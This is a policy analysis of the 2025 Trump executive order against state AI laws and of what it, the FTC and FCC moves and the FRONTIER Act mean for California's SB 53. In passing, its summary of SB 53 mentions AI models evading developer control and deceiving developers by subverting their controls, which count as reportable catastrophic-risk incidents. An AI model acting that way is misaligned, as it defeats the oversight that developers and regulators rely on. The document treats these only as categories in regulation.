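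In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after Trump's September instruction that agencies call AI "super intelligence". *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 13 memo under which the new body will absorb the litigation task force. The new body can still sue states, but it also sets priorities for prosecuting AI crime. The guidance that the Department of Justice (2026) issued with it on December 3 explains how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programs and doesn't address challenges to state laws.

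### The Commerce Department's list

Section 4 required the Commerce Department to publish, by March 11, 2026, an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify at least those that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Being on the list would not invalidate a law, but other parts of the order depend on the list. It can supply targets for lawsuits, it determines which states lose broadband money, and its publication starts a deadline for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

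The order's main difficulty is that it never defines "onerous". Crowell & Moring had made the same complaint about "burdensome", the word used in the draft, and asked how an agency would decide which outputs are truthful. In a February letter, two Republican representatives, Evans (2026) of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked for Colorado's act, New York's RAISE Act and New York City's rule on hiring tools to be included among the onerous laws. The city's rule, which covers bias audits, resembles Colorado's act, but adding the RAISE Act would have extended the campaign well beyond "woke AI".

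The department missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April that the department had neither completed nor announced the list, and the Justice Department took action against Colorado without waiting for it. The list seems not to have appeared since. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of the year's federal moves, covers the order, the White House's framework for Congress and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but doesn't mention a Commerce list. Axios also reported that the White House was intervening directly in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, which requires no legal authority.

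### Broadband money

Like Cruz's version of the moratorium, Section 5 ties federal funding to states' AI laws. It makes states with laws on the Commerce list ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. It also directs every agency to consider whether it can attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period.

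Congress may attach conditions to federal money. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but required conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), a case about Medicaid, the court added that threatening to withhold enough money can amount to coercion. Medicaid supplied more than a tenth of the average state's budget. BEAD's leftover money is a one-time sum of up to $21 billion for all the states and territories, so a coercion argument would probably fail.

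States have a better argument about who imposed the condition, because the power to spend belongs to Congress and an agency can add only the conditions that a statute allows. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) lists the uses the BEAD law permits: connecting community institutions, mapping, wiring apartment buildings, encouraging people to use broadband, and any other use the agency finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the program". That last phrase is broad, but it covers how a state spends the money and does not obviously let the agency refuse the money because of an unrelated state law. To connect the two, the order requires the department to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband deployment, but a rule about hiring software, for example, does not make it harder to lay fiber. The Senate also voted against a similar condition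 in 2025, which does not help the administration's case.

The administration has not tested the theory. The notice tying the money to AI laws was due in March, but the department did not release it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan within two months, and in June the head of the department's telecommunications agency promised guidance "this summer". On September 3 the agency said some of the $21 billion would instead go to another round of network building, and the next day it said further guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan (2026), *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. Roll Call's account of the new round mentions no condition about AI laws. At the end of September, a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the rest of the guidance.

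The delay holds up the money for every state, including those without an AI law the administration dislikes. It also leaves states with less to lose, because the administration can't threaten to withhold money already spent on new networks.

### The FCC and the FTC

The order also uses two independent commissions to seek grounds for preempting state laws. Section 6 directs the FCC chairman to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The proceeding is due 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws it considers onerous, so there is no deadline until Commerce does so.

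The FCC would struggle to justify such a standard. Ropes & Gray point to section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC preempt state rules that prevent a company from providing a "telecommunications service". A language model is not a telecommunications service in any ordinary sense. A federal appeals court held in Mozilla v. FCC (2019) that the commission could not issue a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws after disclaiming authority over broadband service. By the same reasoning, if the FCC has no power to regulate AI models, it could not stop states from regulating them.

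Section 7 instructed the chairman of the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the agency enforces, overrides state AI laws. The argument is that a model altered to satisfy a state's views on fairness gives customers untrue answers, so the state is requiring deception that federal law forbids. On July 1, nearly four months late, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement. The statement says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had repealed that law seven weeks earlier, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

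EPIC told the FTC in its comments that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is probably right about a policy statement, which only announces how an agency reads the law. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The FTC Act could still preempt a state law that conflicted with it, but a court would have to find the conflict. States have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the act for decades, often in cooperation with the FTC, which makes it difficult to argue that Congress meant the act to displace them.

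The claimed conflict is also doubtful on the facts. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. If a company adjusts its hiring software to reduce a disparity and tells employers so, it isn't misleading anyone. The theory would fit a state law that required false answers and forbade the company to disclose them, but Colorado's law did neither. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

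### The recommendation to Congress

Only Congress can enact the uniform federal framework that the order's supporters want, one that preempts conflicting state laws. Section 8 is in effect an admission of this, because it directed two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for such legislation. The recommendation could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

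The White House published the result on March 20, 2026. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, with the drafting left to Congress. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". By late November, Congress had not turned it into law.

The exemptions limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress, and Congress can still preempt more or fewer state laws than the White House recommends. They do not apply to lawsuits or grant conditions, so the Justice Department could challenge a state's child-safety law under section 3 while the White House was asking Congress to leave such laws alone.

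## What has the push meant for California's SB 53?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over it. The more serious threat has come from Congress, where a bipartisan House bill would replace most of SB 53 with similar federal duties.

### What the law requires

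California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore doesn't cover biased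 hiring software or deepfakes.

Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model could pose such a risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) from theft. SB 53 doesn't set a required level of safety. Each company chooses its own thresholds, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

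Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the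 disclosure and reporting rules.

Under SB 53, California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The state will then treat developers that follow the federal standard as complying with its own. This applies only to incident reporting and does not commit California to withdrawing the rest of the law once Congress acts. Newsom did, however, present SB 53 partly as a response to federal inaction. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes his signing statement, which described the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

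### Why did the signed order leave California out?

The leaked draft of Trump's order attacked SB 53 as a law based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might cause a catastrophe. The signed order drops that passage and singles out Colorado's law, probably because it was the easier target. The administration could argue that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination pushes a model toward untrue answers, but that argument is hard to make against SB 53, which requires companies to publish documents. The deletion doesn't legally protect SB 53, though, because the Commerce Department can still put it on the list of "onerous" laws.

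When the legislature passed SB 53, no AI model had caused a disaster on the scale the bill describes, so the draft had a point. That would be a good argument against banning a type of model, but it is a much weaker one against requiring disclosure, which costs a large company fairly little and helps show whether the suspicion is justified.

### Which parts of the order could reach SB 53?

The order's First Amendment complaint about compelled disclosure fits SB 53 most closely, because most of the law consists of disclosure requirements. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Much of a transparency report, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports, easily meets that standard.

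The safety framework is more open to legal challenge. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that its thresholds for catastrophic risk are opinions too. California would reply that a framework describes the company's own engineering procedures and that the state does not tell the company what to conclude. California's argument seems stronger, but it isn't certain to win. Incident reports are safer from challenge than the framework, since they go to a government office and the company doesn't have to tell the public anything.

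The planned FCC standard for reporting and disclosure is even closer to SB 53's subject. If valid, it could override SB 53's requirements for the framework, transparency reports and incident reports wherever they conflicted with it. But the FCC probably lacks authority over AI models. California could also easily avoid a conflict over incident reports by designating the federal standard and accepting compliance with it.

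The FTC's theory about "truthful outputs" hardly applies to SB 53. The law does not dictate a model's answers, so it can't require a deceptive one. It also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to the commission's work against deception.

Almost none of these instruments can reach SB 53's whistleblower protection, because it restricts how an employer treats its staff and requires no public statement about a model. The Justice Department could still challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause, but states have long regulated employment within their borders. That argument is also weak against the rest of SB 53, because a developer can comply by writing documents, without retraining anything. Only the broadband condition could put pressure on the whole law at once, though California could keep SB 53 by giving up the money.

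The order's exemptions do not protect SB 53, because they limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress. Even in those recommendations, the exemption for a state's own use of AI might cover at most CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state is to plan under SB 53.

The Justice Department also has no easy way to challenge SB 53 in court. The civil rights statute it used to join xAI's suit in Colorado does not cover First Amendment claims. The department can file a brief in someone else's First Amendment case, but a company would have to sue first, and developers have little reason to challenge a law that mostly requires documents they already publish.

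### New York, Illinois and OpenAI's request

The order did not deter New York from enacting a frontier AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. New York then amended the act to follow SB 53, replacing its ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk with a requirement, like California's, to publish frameworks. It kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which its legislature passed shortly before the first major House draft appeared, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

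New York's alignment with SB 53 weakens the patchwork argument for this type of law, because a company that complies with SB 53 has already done much of the work needed to comply in New York. The federal push may have contributed to this alignment, since a state that copies an existing law is harder to accuse of adding another set of rules. But New York also had ordinary reasons to want the same rules as California, where most of the developers are based.

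In 2026 California judged that an incident involving OpenAI models fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, an unusual request given that its president was helping to fund the campaign against state AI rules.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must report deception by a model even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model was subverting the developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. As a result, the state may never hear of near misses, which regulators could learn from before anyone dies. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, which gives the state a regular opportunity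 to fix this.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, that how California carries out the law affects AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### The June draft

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 attempts, it offered a federal standard in exchange for preemption. The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. It also protected whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) described the draft's transparency and incident-reporting section as similar to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

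In return, the states would have lost power over AI developers for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use and deploy models. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The distinction would have made little difference to SB 53, because California would have stopped enforcing the law either way. The draft would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking.

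On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to take the preemption out, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A real federal standard had thus not settled the argument, and opposition still came almost equally from both parties.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. They introduced the revised bill on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers the safety provisions of the June draft and leaves out much of the rest.

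The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follow those in SB 53, including the 10²⁶ threshold and much of the definition of catastrophic risk, but the bill is stricter in several ways. It requires a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer follows its framework. The very largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also counts any theft of weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, which would close the gap in California's definition.

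Section 9(b), the preemption clause, bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The word "new" makes that less certain than the summary suggests. SB 53's duties would be older than the federal act, so California could argue that they are not new and that the clause blocks only later laws. But the clause also includes the word "enforce", which would add little if existing laws were safe. "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties, in which case a state might keep any requirement that merely duplicates them. A court might well accept the sponsors' reading, but the sponsors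 could remove the doubt by naming the three statutes in the bill.

Section 9 is narrower than the June freeze, but it has no expiry date. Its ban on state rules covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's federal duties apply only above the computing threshold. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, no federal disclosure duty would apply and California could not create one. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them.

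SB 53's framework duty could also lapse months before the federal one began. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on an online forum, also points out that the preemption does not depend on the federal duties surviving in court. A simple fix for both problems is to let each state rule lapse only while an equivalent federal rule is in force.

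The bill would leave California some power over the companies. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, potentially much more than SB 53 allows. But California could no longer strengthen the rules itself, as OpenAI asked it to do.

### What would remain of SB 53?

California's whistleblower protections would largely survive the FRONTIER Act because the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower provisions and section 9(b) does not mention the subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the bill lets anyone report an incident but does not stop an employer from firing them. That is right about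 federal law, but employees in California would keep SB 53's protection when they reported a catastrophic danger, and an older state law protects workers who report violations of federal law. The omission would most hurt employees in states without such laws.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan instead proposed floor preemption, which would leave stricter state rules in force. The table compares its likely effect on SB 53 with that of section 9(b) as the sponsors interpret it.

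| Part of SB 53 | Under section 9(b) | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ends; a federal framework and yearly audit replace it | Survives alongside the federal duties |
| Transparency reports | End; federal reports replace them | Survive, and California can ask for more |
| Incident reports | End; the attorney general can opt in to federal reports | Survive, but the broader federal definition also applies |
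| Whistleblower protection | Mostly survives | Survives |
| Power to pass stricter disclosure rules | Ends | Survives |

Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which of two rules is more protective, which is not always obvious. New York's deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than California's. But SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with $500 million in yearly revenue, while coverage under the FRONTIER Act depends mainly on AI spending, so each law covers some companies that the other misses. The simplest solution is to let a state rule stand whenever a company can obey both it and the federal rule. The industry would object that this restores the patchwork, and would be partly right, since companies would again have to check every state's law as well as the federal one.

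### What the midterms change

The FRONTIER Act had not left the House Energy and Commerce Committee by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It too would override state AI laws. On the day of Trahan's floor proposal, a third group released the outline of another bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

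Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Until then, Republican leaders could try to attach preemption to this year's defense bill or another must-pass measure, but they would still need Democratic votes in the Senate, as they did in 2025.

From January, Democrats will control both chambers and decide which bills reach a vote. Axios reported in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework instead of the Obernolte–Trahan deal. Democratic control makes a moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them very unlikely. Congress could still preempt SB 53, because many Democrats accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. Trump can veto a bill that he thinks leaves the states too much power, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. A compromise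 would probably need to include some preemption to satisfy Trump and federal duties at least as strict as California's to satisfy Democrats. If the two sides cannot agree, SB 53 stays in force.
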